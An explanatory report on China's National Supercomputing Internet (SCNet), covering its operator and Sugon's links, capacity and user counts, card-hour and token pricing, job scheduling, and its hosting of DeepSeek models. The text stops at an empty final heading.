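# China's National Supercomputing Internet as a Marketplace for AI Computing and Models

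## What the National Supercomputing Internet is and who runs it

The National Supercomputing Internet (SCNet) is a state-backed Chinese platform that connects computing centres in different cities and sells time on their machines through one website, scnet.cn. Ma (2026), in *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips*, lists among its users university researchers, institutes and small companies that want substantial computing power without paying for their own data centre. Construction began in 2023 under the guidance of the Ministry of Science and Technology. Sugon, a large Chinese computer maker, supplies the platform's biggest machine and is involved in much of the rest of the platform.

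SCNet's home page looks much like an online shop. It offers computing time for AI and scientific work, storage, cloud servers, and "bare metal" servers, meaning whole physical machines. It also has an app store with software, datasets, source code and ready-made AI models. SCNet's *AI Services* page offers developers open models to download or adapt, notebooks for writing code in the browser, and tools for deploying models. Its *HPC Service* page, for scientific computing, advertises more than 1,000 installed applications for fields such as weather, life sciences and industrial simulation. Users can also call models hosted by the platform without renting a machine, which the industry calls model as a service (MaaS).

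### Scientific computing, AI computing and their units

Scientific computing, which the site files under HPC (high-performance computing), mostly means simulating things such as the weather, a new alloy or the air flowing over a car. The program moves the simulated system forward in many small steps, each starting from the results of the last, so rounding errors can build up. To limit these errors, such programs usually use 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. AI can work with much less precision because a neural network's parameters are approximate to begin with, and 16 bits (about three digits) or fewer are often enough. In *算力，凭什么“选中”郑州？*, a feature for the newspaper Henan Daily, 师 and 郭 (2026) explain more simply that forecasts and molecular simulations need many decimal places, while training a large model needs only a roughly right answer.

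A chip can usually do many more low-precision operations per second than high-precision ones, so a computer that is excellent for AI may be mediocre for physics.

Training sets a model's parameters from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both depend on accelerator cards, which are processor boards built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Chinese sources often call them GPU cards or just "cards". The Chinese-designed card on SCNet is the DCU, or Deep Computing Unit.

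AI computing time is measured in card-hours, where one card-hour is one card running for one hour. Eight cards running for a day use 192 card-hours. Researchers at an AI institute in Henan told 师 and 郭 that one of their training runs needs about 500 GPUs at once and about 400,000 card-hours in total, or 33 days of continuous running. Scientific computing is usually measured in core-hours, where one core-hour is one processor core running for one hour. A core is a small part of a processor and does far less AI arithmetic than a card, so there is no useful conversion between the two units. Model calls are measured in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads or writes.

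### Origins and purpose

Construction of the platform began in April 2023, according to the science ministry, and it launched in Tianjin on 11 April 2024. Xinhua's *China Launches National Supercomputing Network to Boost Digital Economy* (2024) reported that the network had over 200 service providers at launch and more than 3,200 products, including AI model training. The stated aim was to ease the imbalance between the supply of and demand for computing power.

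*超算互联网白皮书* (2024), published shortly before by 超算互联网联合体, the consortium that supports the project, shows more clearly what that meant in practice. The white paper proposes running China's existing supercomputers the way internet companies run services, to make the machines easier to use, get more work out of them and build up a Chinese software ecosystem. Qian Depei, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the foreword as head of the project's general expert group. At the launch he put more emphasis on AI, calling it an opportunity to drive joint innovation across hardware, algorithms, applications and systems.

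The network had more than 20 centres in 14 provinces, according to a December 2024 profile of the platform hosted by China Daily. Seven more centres joined on one day in August 2025, taking the total past 30, according to *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线* in 证券时报 (Securities Times) and the related reports beside it. In May 2026 the network still had a little over 30 centres in 14 provinces.

In April 2026 China's leadership made computing one of "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). SCNet is only part of the computing network. The same article puts the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026 (an exaflop is a quintillion operations per second). SCNet's share is hard to work out because its headline totals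 count cores and cards but not their speed.

### The operator and Sugon's double role

Who runs the platform is clearer than who owns it. In *国家发改委“点名”郑州超算互联网核心节点*, a report for China Science Daily, 赵 (2026) describes national ministries as leading its construction. The consortium, which had more than 200 members by August 2025, involves the industry, but users sign up with a company.

曙光智算信息技术有限公司 (Shuguang Zhisuan Information Technology) operates the platform and provides its services, according to 曙光智算's privacy statement, *隐私政策声明* (2026). The statement uses "Supercomputing Internet" as shorthand for the company. 曙光智算's user agreement of the same date, *超算互联网平台用户协议* (2026), also uses the shorthand in its body but has the company's full name on its cover. The company took over on 20 January 2026 from 先进计算（天津）信息技术有限公司, whose name translates as Advanced Computing (Tianjin) Information Technology.

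Shuguang is Sugon's Chinese brand name, so the two firms are almost certainly connected. Neither document lists the operator's shareholders, so the size of any Sugon stake is unclear.

Sugon also built the machine at the core node, the platform's largest site, in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. Sugon's chairman, Li Jun, and the governor of Henan jointly announced the site's formal opening on 9 July 2026 (赵, 2026, *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线！*). Li also heads a national research centre for high-performance computer engineering, which suggests how closely company and state overlap here. Sugon vice-presidents present the platform's statistics at conferences. The company also owns part of Hygon, which supplies processors and DCU chips for its servers. A Sugon filing in 中国证券报 (2026) values that holding at about 7 billion yuan at the end of 2025, more than three-quarters of Sugon's long-term equity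 investments.

So Sugon can gain from the platform's growth both as a seller of machines and as a shareholder in the chip supplier. A company with Sugon's brand name runs the marketplace and also sells there, and its "flagship store" is among the shops featured on the home page. Most of the published figures therefore come from a party with a commercial interest in reporting large numbers, though that doesn't make them false.

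Customers are also poorly placed to correct them. In the user agreement, 曙光智算 forbids "negative publicity" about the platform and reserves the right to freeze the accounts and delete the data of users who break its rules. Even if the company never enforces that clause, a research group with complaints about queues or failed jobs has a reason to keep them private.

The US Commerce Department added Sugon to its Entity List in June 2019, so suppliers need a licence to send it goods and technology covered by US export rules. SCNet's users must confirm that they are not the target of any country's trade restrictions or sanctions, a condition that Sugon itself might not be able to meet.

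### Capacity in 2026

The core node also has management and scheduling functions for the wider network, but its main contribution so far has been its size. Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026) reported the first two stages of its growth, and 证券时报 reported the third. The table's last totals for the whole platform come from a speech by Sugon vice-president Cao Zhennan on 12 September, which 每日经济新闻's *国家超算互联网用户突破170万* (2026) summarised.

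| Date of report or event (2026) | Core node | Whole platform | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | over 30,000 cards, trial operation | – | Xinhua |
| 14 April | 60,000 cards | – | Xinhua |
| 16 April | – | over 3 million cores, over 200,000 cards | Ma |
| 9 July | over 100,000 cards, formal opening | – | 证券时报 |
| 20 July | – | over 3.5 million cores, over 250,000 cards | 师 and 郭 |
| 12 September | – | over 3.5 million cores, over 250,000 cards | 每日经济新闻 |

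Zhengzhou held about 40% of the platform's cards in July, up from about 30% in April. Of the roughly 50,000 cards the platform added between those months, about 40,000 were at Zhengzhou. These figures are approximate because nearly every number in the table is a rounded minimum, but they show that the project, which set out to pool scattered machines, has recently grown mostly by adding one very large new machine.

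It is less certain how many of the 100,000 cards were working in July. On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, cited the core node as a major project. Its spokesperson described "数万" (tens of thousands) of domestic AI chips running stably there, according to the report by 赵. The wording may have been loose, or some of the cards may not yet have been in service.

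Later accounts come closer to the full number. In September, Jiang Dandong, another Sugon vice-president, spoke of a materials simulation on 90,000 of the node's cards, according to *“大国重器”从专业工具走向“人人可用”* (赵, 2026). Outside judges have looked at evidence covering a smaller part of the machine. In November, *国家超算互联网助两项成果夺冠入围2026年戈登·贝尔奖* (赵, 2026) reported that a weather model run on 24,576 of the node's accelerators had reached the 2026 finals of the Gordon Bell Prize for climate modelling, a leading award in the field.

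### Registered users

The platform had more than 120,000 users, according to the December 2024 profile. In July 2026, 师 and 郭 reported over 1.4 million registered users and more than 11.3 million monthly visits. Cao reported over 1.7 million registered users in September, an increase of roughly 300,000 in under two months.

Free computing may explain a good part of the summer's rise. From the core node's opening in July, each new user got 200 card-hours, 10 million tokens and 500 GB of storage for registering, as 赵 reported at the time. Existing users earned 20 card-hours for each friend they brought in, up to 1,000. These offers gave students in particular a strong reason to register and invite others.

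The 1.7 million total is also a poor measure of how many people use the platform, and is best read as a number of sign-ups. The user agreement allows one person or organisation to hold several accounts. The operator may close an account after twelve months without a login if no paid or other service on it is still running, but is not required to, so dormant accounts can stay in the count indefinitely.

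### How much of the computing power is Chinese

Sugon executives gave two figures for the domestic share of computing power. Cao put it at over 95% on 12 September, and Jiang put it at over 99% on 23 September, with the same totals of 3.5 million cores and 250,000 cards.

The two statements are technically compatible, because anything over 99% is also over 95%. Cao may have used an older or more cautious minimum. The two figures are unlikely to reflect a real change on a single measure. If the share had risen from about 95% to about 99% by number of cards, the platform would have had to replace some 10,000 foreign cards with Chinese ones in under two weeks, with no visible change in the total.

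Alternatively, the two men may have been measuring different things. In the report by 赵, Jiang's percentage directly follows the core and card totals and appears to be a share of them. In 每日经济新闻, Cao's follows the numbers of users and completed jobs, with no stated base. The Chinese word for computing power, 算力, is ambiguous because it can refer to a stock of chips or to the operations per second they can perform. A share by speed would also depend on the precision chosen. In these reports, neither executive explained whether "domestic" means designed in China, manufactured there, or both. Both figures support the claim that Chinese hardware makes up nearly all of the platform, but the four-point gap between them is not evidence of progress in replacing foreign chips.

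## How computing time is priced and how jobs are assigned to machines

### Buying computing time

Customers first open an account. SCNet's developer documentation page *查询用户信息* shows that each user's record includes a name, address, account status and balance. The balance suggests that customers pay in advance. China Telecom's cloud business, 天翼云, requires customers to verify their real names and add money to their accounts before ordering, and SCNet probably does much the same.

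The customer then picks a product from SCNet's shop, which also has a trial zone. Someone who wants to adapt an AI model would probably rent a notebook. SCNet's instructions for ordering a notebook by program, *创建Notebook实例*, list fields for the region, the type and number of cards, and the software image (a ready-made bundle of operating system and tools). The example order is for one DCU, with a version of the AI library PyTorch packaged for that card.

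A single query in SCNet's *查询Notebook资源* can cover several regions, so customers can compare sites before they order. Its example is a server with eight Nvidia L20 cards, and a code in the notebook instructions seems to refer to Nvidia's RTX 4090. The catalogue has therefore probably included some foreign cards, although examples in software documents are often years out of date.

The process is simpler in the browser. *在 Scnet 上微调 Stable Diffusion 3 模型*, a blog post about adapting an image generator, describes buying the model in the store, choosing one 64 GB card and a PyTorch environment, and writing code once the notebook started. Because the model came from the store, the user did not need to download it from Hugging Face, the American model-sharing site.

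For scientific computing, SCNet lets users submit jobs from a command line, a graphical interface or a template. Its instructions for programmers show what happens underneath:

1. The user's program requests the list of regions open to the account. In SCNet's *获取授权区域*, each region comes with its own addresses for jobs, files and containers, and with a username and home directory for that user.
2. It looks up the region's scheduler, the program that decides which job runs on which servers, and when. The example in SCNet's *查询集群信息* is Slurm, which many of the world's supercomputers use.
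3. It lists the queues under that scheduler. SCNet's *查询用户可访问队列* has fields for free servers, the most cards one job can use, the longest permitted run and a charge rate.
4. It submits the job to one of those queues, where the job waits for a free machine.

The sample queue has one server with 32 cores and four DCUs, and no free servers, so a new job would have to wait.

SCNet describes its HPC service as four layers. The resource layer connects the computing centres, and the platform layer hides the differences between their machines. The service layer combines computing time with software and data, and the application layer covers the fields that use the service, such as oil and gas or biology. SCNet's AI service has similar layers, with the scheduling system in a "middle platform" between the hardware and the community's models and datasets. The platform layer appears to hide only part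 of the underlying system, since programmers still have to deal with regions, schedulers and queues, according to the developer documents.

### What a card-hour costs

The text of SCNet's home page, service pages and developer documents gives no price in yuan for a card-hour or core-hour, though customers presumably see one when they order. The charge rate in the sample queue is 1, which looks like a multiplier on a base price. In *国家超算互联网也有“618大促”*, 赵 (2026) reported "tiered" prices for computing during a June sale, also without figures. SCNet charges separately for model calls, by use or by monthly plan, according to its *快速开始*.

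The best clue to the price of a card-hour is the free new-user package of July 2026, which was worth about 1,000 yuan according to 赵. It included 200 card-hours as well as tokens and storage, so this valuation puts a card-hour at no more than 5 yuan. At 天翼云's cheapest rate for file storage, the package's 500 GB would cost 180 yuan for 30 days. If the storage lasted that long, subtracting its cost would leave about 4 yuan for each card-hour.

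Even the 5-yuan ceiling is approximate, because "a thousand yuan" is a round number from a promotion and sellers have an incentive to overstate the value of their gifts. 赵 also doesn't name the card.

Two hundred card-hours would keep one card running for just over eight days, or eight cards for 25 hours. That is enough to test a program or adapt a small model. The Henan institute's training run of 400,000 card-hours would use 2,000 of these packages and cost 2 million yuan at 5 yuan per card-hour.

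New users could also earn another 20 free card-hours by filling in their research field and computing preferences. To earn the maximum of 1,000 card-hours from invitations, worth at most 5,000 yuan on the same valuation, a user had to bring in 50 friends. Teams that submitted examples of their AI work could apply for up to "a thousand cards" of Chinese computing power, but it is unclear for how long.

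The platform set out from the beginning to be the "Taobao" of computing, after Alibaba's shopping site, according to 赵 (2026) in *国家超算互联网“双11”*. In November it held a sale for Singles' Day, China's big online shopping festival. 赵 reported that the sale ran until the end of the month and included 400 yuan off purchases of 2,000 yuan, along with rewards for referrals. What a customer pays can therefore depend on the month and on referrals.

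Other sellers publish their prices. The figures below come from 天翼云's *计费说明* (undated) and three university price lists. HKUST(GZ), the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, published two of them, *Resource Pricing (HPC Phase I & II)* (2024) and *Resource Pricing (HPC Phase III)* (2025). The third is Hangzhou Dianzi University's *2026年度杭州电子科技大学超算中心收费标准* (2026).

| Seller | Prices from | Card | Yuan per card-hour | Yuan per core-hour |
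|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNet | July 2026 | not named | at most about 5 (implied by package) | – |
| 天翼云 | undated | Nvidia A100, 40 GB | 11.34 | 0.05 |
| 天翼云 | undated | Nvidia A10, 24 GB | 3.33 | 0.05 |
| HKUST(GZ) | September 2024 | Nvidia A800 | 1.60–4.00 | 0.02–0.06 |
| HKUST(GZ) | September 2025 | "ACD" | 2.40–6.00 | – |
| Hangzhou Dianzi University | 2026 | Nvidia A100 | 3.00 | 0.03 |
| Hangzhou Dianzi University | 2026 | Moore Threads S4000 (Chinese) | 1.50 | 0.03 |

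SCNet's implied price is less than half of what 天翼云 charges per hour for an A100, but more than 天翼云 charges for the less powerful A10. 天翼云 also rents the A100 for 5,520 yuan a month, or about 7.67 yuan an hour for a customer who uses it around the clock. Processor cores and memory cost extra. The Hangzhou prices are for the university's own users, and both universities probably subsidise their machines, so a company couldn't expect to pay so little.

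It is hard to tell from hourly prices whether SCNet is cheap, because a card-hour measures time, not work. If a card at 4 yuan an hour needs three hours for a job that an A100 finishes in one, the job costs 12 yuan on the cheaper card and 11.34 yuan on the A100. According to the December 2024 profile hosted by China Daily, SCNet's computing is 20–30% cheaper on average than similar commercial offers, but the profile doesn't list the cards or sellers it compared. A fair test would run the same job on SCNet and a competing service and compare the bills.

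HKUST(GZ)'s lowest and highest rates are for the same type of card, but customers who pay more get higher priority in the queue. SCNet could use its charge rates in the same way.

### What "unified scheduling" can mean

Chinese officials and journalists often credit SCNet with unified scheduling, which can mean several different things. One is a shared catalogue and login, so that customers can find many centres' machines in one place. Another is automatic placement, where the platform picks a suitable site and the whole job runs there. A third is splitting one job across several sites at once.

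According to SCNet's developer documents, a user can list the regions open to an account and look up cards in several of them at once, which is good evidence for the common catalogue.

The evidence for automatic placement is weaker. According to 师 and 郭, users needn't care where the computing power comes from, because they submit a task online and the system matches it to the best resource. 刘 and 师 (2026) say in *算力，正在重新“耕种”中原* that the core node was the first in China to provide unified access and scheduling for different kinds of machines in different regions. Neither article explains how the system chooses a site or how many jobs it places. In the developer documents, by contrast, a notebook order already includes the region. Both accounts could be accurate if newer software fills in the region for the customer. On 天翼云's scheduling platform, the customer describes the job, chooses a placement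 strategy such as "lowest cost", and then confirms the purchase.

The best place to run a job depends on where its data is stored as well as where cards are free. SCNet users have a home directory in each region, so their data may be in a different city from the free cards. They can move files between sites with SCNet's transfer tool, but moving 50 TB over a 1 Gbit/s connection takes more than four and a half days. A customer with that much data might do better to wait in the queue where the data is stored.

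The evidence is weakest for splitting one job across sites. The notebook order has a field for only one region, and the 45,000-card atomic-level simulation that 师 and 郭 describe ran inside the core node. 刘 and 师 do report that the platform's scientific agent breaks a request into smaller tasks and finds resources for each, but this is much easier than splitting a training run. For example, one site could generate candidate molecules and send a short list of the best to another site for simulation.

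### Why a training run is hard to split

Suppose two sites want to train a model with 70 billion parameters together. Each keeps a full copy of the model and works on different training examples. After every step, each site has a correction for every parameter, and the two sites have to average their corrections before they continue, or their copies will drift apart. With 2 bytes per correction, the arithmetic is:

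70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB = 1,120 gigabits

1,120 gigabits ÷ 100 gigabits per second = 11.2 seconds

So even a 100 Gbit/s link with no other traffic needs about 11 seconds to send the corrections once. If each step took 10 seconds to compute, the exchange would more than double the length of the step and add about 13 days over 100,000 steps. SCNet advertises 100–200 Gbit/s for its high-speed network, but that probably refers to connections inside each site, and links between cities may be slower.

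The sites can reduce the delay by sending some corrections while they are still computing others. They can also train separately for, say, 500 steps before combining their results, which would cut the total exchange time in this example to about 37 minutes, though the model may learn less well. Training across sites is possible, but it needs special methods that a shared catalogue and login don't provide.

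### Zhengzhou's five milliseconds

Supporters of the core node argue that its location makes it suitable for training. Sun Wei, an expert at the node's engineering centre, told 师 and 郭 that Zhengzhou is a hub of the national internet and that training is extremely sensitive to delay, much like a video call. Zhang Kun, a researcher at the Henan Academy of Social Sciences, said data from Zhengzhou can reach most major Chinese cities within 5 milliseconds.

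The figure is plausible for some of them. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so it can cover at most 1,000 km one way in 5 milliseconds. Beijing and Shanghai are both within that distance in a straight line, but Guangzhou is about 1,300 km away.

But the delay between cities matters very little for training, because nearly all the traffic in a training run passes between cards in the same cluster. Sun described the cluster's internal network as the hardest part to build. A researcher in Shanghai uploads the data, starts the run and checks on it now and then, so a delay of 50 milliseconds per message instead of 5 would not be noticeable in a run that takes 33 days.

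A short network delay wouldn't make the split training run practical either. The delay would add only 5 milliseconds to an exchange that already takes 11.2 seconds because of the amount of data. Zhengzhou's location is more useful for interactive work, such as typing in a notebook or using a remote desktop. For training, high-capacity connections help with uploading large datasets, and the nearby lake that cools the machine room may well be a bigger advantage than the city's geographic position.

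### Other national platforms

SCNet is one of several Chinese projects for sharing computing power. It began under the science ministry, while the industry ministry guides the China Computing Platform. Henan has a provincial scheduling platform linked to computing hubs in other regions, and Tianyi Cloud (天翼云) sells computing time from several providers through its platform.

SCNet's platform handles accounts, the catalogue and orders, while each site's scheduler assigns jobs to its servers and sets when they run. 刘 and 师 report that SCNet has joined the "national integrated" scheduling system for computing networks, but they don't say whether that system can send jobs to SCNet's machines or only monitor how much capacity they have.

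The planned national computing grid is still mostly at the stage of cataloguing computing resources. In China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, described a three-stage plan. The first stage, about 70% complete, gathers the country's computing resources into one database with live updates. In the second, over the next five years, the grid should begin to coordinate jobs within companies or between cooperating firms. In the last stage, perhaps one or two decades away, jobs would move freely between providers without users knowing where they run.

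That last stage sounds a lot like what 师 and 郭, in an article published the same day, described as already available on SCNet. SCNet has an easier task because it only coordinates centres that have joined its platform. Still, Gao's timetable is a good reason to doubt 师 and 郭's claim that scheduling across separate centres is already as simple as turning on a tap.

### Waiting times and reliability

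Customers need to know how long jobs wait, how busy the machines are and how often runs fail, but SCNet's service pages and developer documents, and the press reports on its opening and sales, don't give these figures. A customer could get some of this information by recording the number of free servers in a queue every hour, but only for queues open to their account.

The Henan institute's researchers told 师 and 郭 that their training runs on rented commercial machines outside SCNet often stopped because the provider took the machines back or other jobs displaced theirs, so they couldn't run several projects at once. This explains why they would want a dependable public service. To find out whether SCNet is dependable, they would need records from long runs on its machines, including the runs that failed.

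## How models and applications are sold, from DeepSeek in 2025 to token plans in 2026

### What the store contains

SCNet has an app store, where companies offer products under their own names, and an AI community for developers. The home page divides the store into six sections. Programs in the SaaS (software as a service) section run on a host's machines, so customers subscribe to them instead of installing them. "Apps" has software tools for different industries, "Tech" has packaged technical solutions, and the other three sections are for models, data and source code.

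The featured shops include STOmics Cloud, which analyses biological data; 十沣科技, which makes engineering simulation software; and the speech company AISpeech (思必驰), which offers language models and voice products. A Beijing research institute also gives access to its quantum computing platform. 赵 reported that by July 2026 the store also had satellite maps and ChatExcel.

The AI community has libraries of models, datasets and machine images, and a "studio" for AI applications. By September the platform had more than 400 agents (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks) and over 13,000 connectors to outside tools, according to 赵.

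In its user agreement, 曙光智算 defines the store's apps as "application templates", which may not be complete programs. It takes no responsibility for software licences, so a laboratory that wants to run a commercial simulation package may need to buy a licence elsewhere. The company may spot-check uploaded software but accepts no duty to monitor all of it.

According to 赵, the platform aimed to be a "Taobao" for models and applications as well as computing power. The comparison fits the app store, where outside merchants sell their products as they do on Taobao, but it fits the rest of the site less well because the platform itself sells model calls.

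### Merchants and orders

In September 2026 the app store had over 880 merchants and over 240,000 orders, according to 每日经济新闻's summary of a speech by Sugon's Cao Zhennan. Xinhua counted just over 200 service providers at the launch in April 2024, so the number of sellers has roughly quadrupled if the two counts are comparable.

240,000 orders ÷ 880 merchants ≈ 273 orders per merchant

240,000 orders ÷ 1.7 million registered users ≈ 0.14 orders per user

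That is about one order for every seven registered users. If the total covers all orders since the launch, the whole store has averaged only about 8,300 a month. A few popular shops may well account for most of them.

Even these figures probably overstate the trade. The Chinese term, 下单量, refers to orders placed, whether or not the customer paid. Some orders were free. *How to Access Free DeepSeek AI Models on China’s Supercomputing Center*, an undated guide for programmers by JD Cloud Developers, says users had to "purchase" a free service to get an access key. If SCNet includes such purchases, a free key and a costly industrial program each count as one order. Cao's published figures don't include the value of the orders, the share that were free or the platform's commission, so nobody can estimate the store's revenue from them.

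### DeepSeek's models on SCNet

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Over the next three weeks, SCNet announced in two posts on the social network Weibo that it had added R1, the general-purpose model V3 and the programming model Coder. It then opened a chat page that people could use without registering or installing anything. The financial news site 鉅亨網 reports both steps without giving dates.

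On 11 February SCNet launched a programme for "AI ecosystem partners". Companies could use DeepSeek's models free for three months through an API, which lets one program call another. Partners also got access to a pool of ten million card-hours, help with marketing, and free computing when they promoted their products. By then SCNet also offered a machine image of the full R1 model, which companies could deploy and adapt on rented cards.

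Ten million card-hours would cover 25 training runs like the Henan institute's, or run about 1,140 cards continuously for a year. But the partners had to share those hours, and 鉅亨網 names nine of them. Two of the nine, AISpeech and 十沣科技, later appeared among the featured shops on the home page, so the programme may have brought in some merchants who stayed.

Individual programmers could get free API access to versions of R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, according to a guide from JD Cloud Developers. The full R1 has 671 billion. The guide lists the largest of the three versions as "DeepSeek-R1:32B", but its sample code uses the more accurate name "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B".

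"Distill" refers to distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. DeepSeek used R1 to help collect about 800,000 examples, many with step-by-step reasoning. It then trained existing open models on those examples, including several from Alibaba's Qwen family. The 32-billion-parameter version is therefore a Qwen model trained to imitate R1's reasoning, and it contains none of R1's own parameters.

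The smaller versions are less capable than R1. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1, 62.1% for the 32-billion-parameter version and 49.1% for the 7-billion-parameter version. A user who found the smallest free model weak therefore could not conclude much about R1.

The smaller models are also far cheaper to run. At one byte per parameter, R1's parameters take up 671 GB and need eleven cards with 64 GB of memory each, while the 7-billion-parameter version needs about 7 GB and fits on one. SCNet's 2026 package implies a price of at most 5 yuan per card per hour, so eleven cards would cost up to 1,320 yuan a day. This helps explain why the platform gave individuals the small models and offered companies an image of the large one to run themselves.

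### Hosting a model and training one

SCNet hosted DeepSeek's models but had no part in training them. DeepSeek trained them on Nvidia chips and published the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a finished model, so anyone whose computers had enough memory could download and run them. Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei offered R1 through their cloud services within about two weeks of its release.

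SCNet's launch mostly involved getting published models to run and putting a web page in front of them. 鉅亨網 overstated this by calling it a deep integration of advanced Chinese AI with the national computing platform. The service was useful because DeepSeek's own was often overloaded in those weeks, and it also brought the platform to the attention of people who had never needed a supercomputer.

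The free period soon led to a paid service. By March 2025, SCNet's documentation had instructions for calling models with a key that recorded usage for billing, and directed customers to a list of models and prices.

### Token plans and promotions in 2026

SCNet now offers three ways to pay for model calls. Pay-as-you-go customers pay by the token. Token Plan subscribers get a monthly allowance of credits to spend on calls, while the Coding Plan measures usage by the number of calls. Each option has its own type of key, and a subscriber who uses the wrong one may incur pay-as-you-go charges instead of using the allowance.

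Credits make it harder to tell what a token costs. If a large model uses more credits per token than a small one, a plan's advertised maximum number of tokens applies only to the cheapest models. Shanghai Telecom sells 250,000 "quota points" for 1 yuan under a similar system, according to City News Service's *Shanghai Telecom Launches First-of-Its-Kind AI Token Packages*.

SCNet began a series of token promotions in March 2026 with a two-week campaign for users of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Agents use many tokens because they typically resend the task history to the model at every step. The technology news site TechNode reported that each user got 10 million free tokens and could renew at prices from 0.1 yuan per million. By 25 March the platform had raised the free allowance to 30 million, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻.

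In June, SCNet offered a monthly subscription for 9.9 yuan, which 赵 described as the main attraction of that month's sale. The sale lasted one month, according to the news site 钛媒体 (TMTPost). 钛媒体 also reported that from 13 August to 13 September, SCNet sold small token packs for the GLM-5 series from the Chinese company Z.ai, much larger packs for six leading models, and four levels of Token Plan.

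The November sale was the most generous. New users could buy 50 million tokens for 0.1 yuan and also claim 100 million for the platform's scientific agents. Until the end of the month, anyone who downloaded the latest version of SCNet's desktop client could use leading models in it without a token limit.

For comparison, TechNode's *China Telecom launches trial AI token subscription plans* (2026) lists China Telecom's prices for households and developers. The manager of a "computing supermarket", quoted in 第一财经's *百万Token只要几块钱 算力价格还在往下降*, put the June market price at "a few yuan" per million tokens and falling. That is one seller's estimate, but it is consistent with China Telecom's developer plans.

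| 2026 | Offer | Yuan per million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | SCNet: 10 million tokens for OpenClaw users | free | TechNode |
| March | SCNet: renewal after the free tokens | from 0.10 | TechNode |
| May | China Telecom: household plans | 0.62–0.99 | TechNode |
| May | China Telecom: developer plans | 2.00–2.66 | TechNode |
| June | "Computing supermarket" | a few yuan | 第一财经 |
| June | SCNet: 9.9 yuan a month for up to 80 million | at least 0.12 | 赵 |
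| August | SCNet: 10 million GLM-5 tokens for 1 yuan | 0.10 | 钛媒体 |
| November | SCNet: 50 million tokens for 0.1 yuan | 0.002 | 赵 |
| November | SCNet: "unlimited" use in the client | no charge per token | 赵 |

If "a few yuan" means 3 yuan, the August price was 1/30 of the market price, and the November pack's price per token was 1/1,500 of it. New users could buy the pack of 50 million tokens for 0.1 yuan. In July, the platform had offered merchants the same number of tokens as a reward for listing a product.

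SCNet's prices in the table are promotional or starting prices. A customer who uses up the 1-yuan GLM-5 pack pays the ordinary price for more. The monthly plan costs 0.12 yuan per million tokens only for someone who uses all 80 million, and someone who uses 8 million pays ten times as much per token.

SiliconFlow also hosts models from the GLM family. In April, its *GLM-5* page listed $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.55 per million output tokens, or roughly 2 and 18 yuan. SCNet's August pack cost at most a twentieth as much per token, though only for the first 10 million tokens.

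### Whether such low prices can last

The platform defends its low prices mainly by arguing that they widen access. Its June campaign was aimed at students, university staff, independent developers and small companies, and 赵 described the high cost of AI as a continuing obstacle for them. In November a manager at the platform gave a more specific reason, reported in *AI4S项目调用词元限时不限量* (袁, 2026). Scientific agents use many tokens because researchers keep adjusting settings and repeating trials, so some groups hesitate to start. Free tokens let a group finish one full trial before deciding whether to spend more.

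The manager also hoped the scheme would speed up the growth of China's own AI ecosystem. Users who try a model on SCNet mostly run it on Chinese cards, often for the first time, and any faults they find help the engineers who adapt software to those cards.

Simple packages may help beginners as much as low prices do. In *Token套餐化,推动中国AI普惠*, a commentary on telecom operators' plans, 陈 argues that pay-per-token services already existed but were too technical for many households and small firms. SCNet's monthly plan could appeal to beginners for the same reason, though its credits and separate keys are not simple.

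Some people doubt that anyone can keep selling tokens so cheaply. 钛媒体's *算力荒，但Token却便宜了，智算云的账该怎么算？*, published in June, reported that the price of computing power had risen by more than 50% since before the Chinese New Year, while the price of a million tokens had fallen from tens of dollars to less than one dollar in two years. It also reported that leading model companies were close to selling at a loss to win users. Providers still have to cover electricity, networks and the depreciation of their machines. Fang Lei, one of the article's main sources, runs a computing company that wants to sell specialised tokens at $20 or more per million, so he has an interest in criticising cheap ones.

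SCNet's own prices allow a rough check. A card-hour is worth about 4 yuan, going by the July package. To earn that much at 0.1 yuan per million tokens, a card would have to process:

4 yuan ÷ 0.1 yuan per million = 40 million tokens per hour ≈ 11,100 tokens per second

GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5*. Each parameter in use takes about two operations, so each token takes about 80 billion. At 11,100 tokens per second, that would be nearly 900 trillion operations per second, almost three times an Nvidia A100's maximum of 312 trillion at 16-bit precision.

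The true cost is lower than this suggests. A host can reuse its work on text the model has already read, and much of the input from agents is repeated. Four yuan per card-hour is also what customers pay, and the platform's own cost may be lower. So a price of 0.1 yuan per million tokens might be possible for some uses. But at the November pack's price of 0.002 yuan per million, a card would need to process 2 billion tokens an hour to earn the same 4 yuan.

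The November price makes sense only as advertising, and SCNet may be able to afford it. If 100,000 new users each bought one pack and used every token, and each million tokens cost the platform 1 yuan, SCNet would receive 10,000 yuan and spend 5 million yuan, or 50 yuan per new user. Most people would use far fewer tokens, which would lower the cost.

Cheap tokens could also put idle cards to use. But Li Bin of Sugon told 中国证券报 in July that agents had made demand for computing very strong this year. If the cards are in such demand, giving away tokens means turning away paying customers. Utilization figures would show whether the cards are closer to idle or fully used.

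SCNet may find it hard to raise prices later. Its model service accepts requests in the formats used by OpenAI and Anthropic, so a developer can move an application to SCNet by changing the web address, the key and the model name. Moving to a competitor that supports the same formats is just as easy, so customers who came for 0.1-yuan tokens have little reason to stay at a price of 3 yuan.

In August, 钛媒体 reported that SCNet intended to serve as a distribution channel for models and a "price reference" for the market. The promotions fit awkwardly with the second aim. Stable list prices could serve as a reference, but other sellers can learn almost nothing about what a token should cost from a flash sale at 0.002 yuan.

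### Models on offer and terms of use

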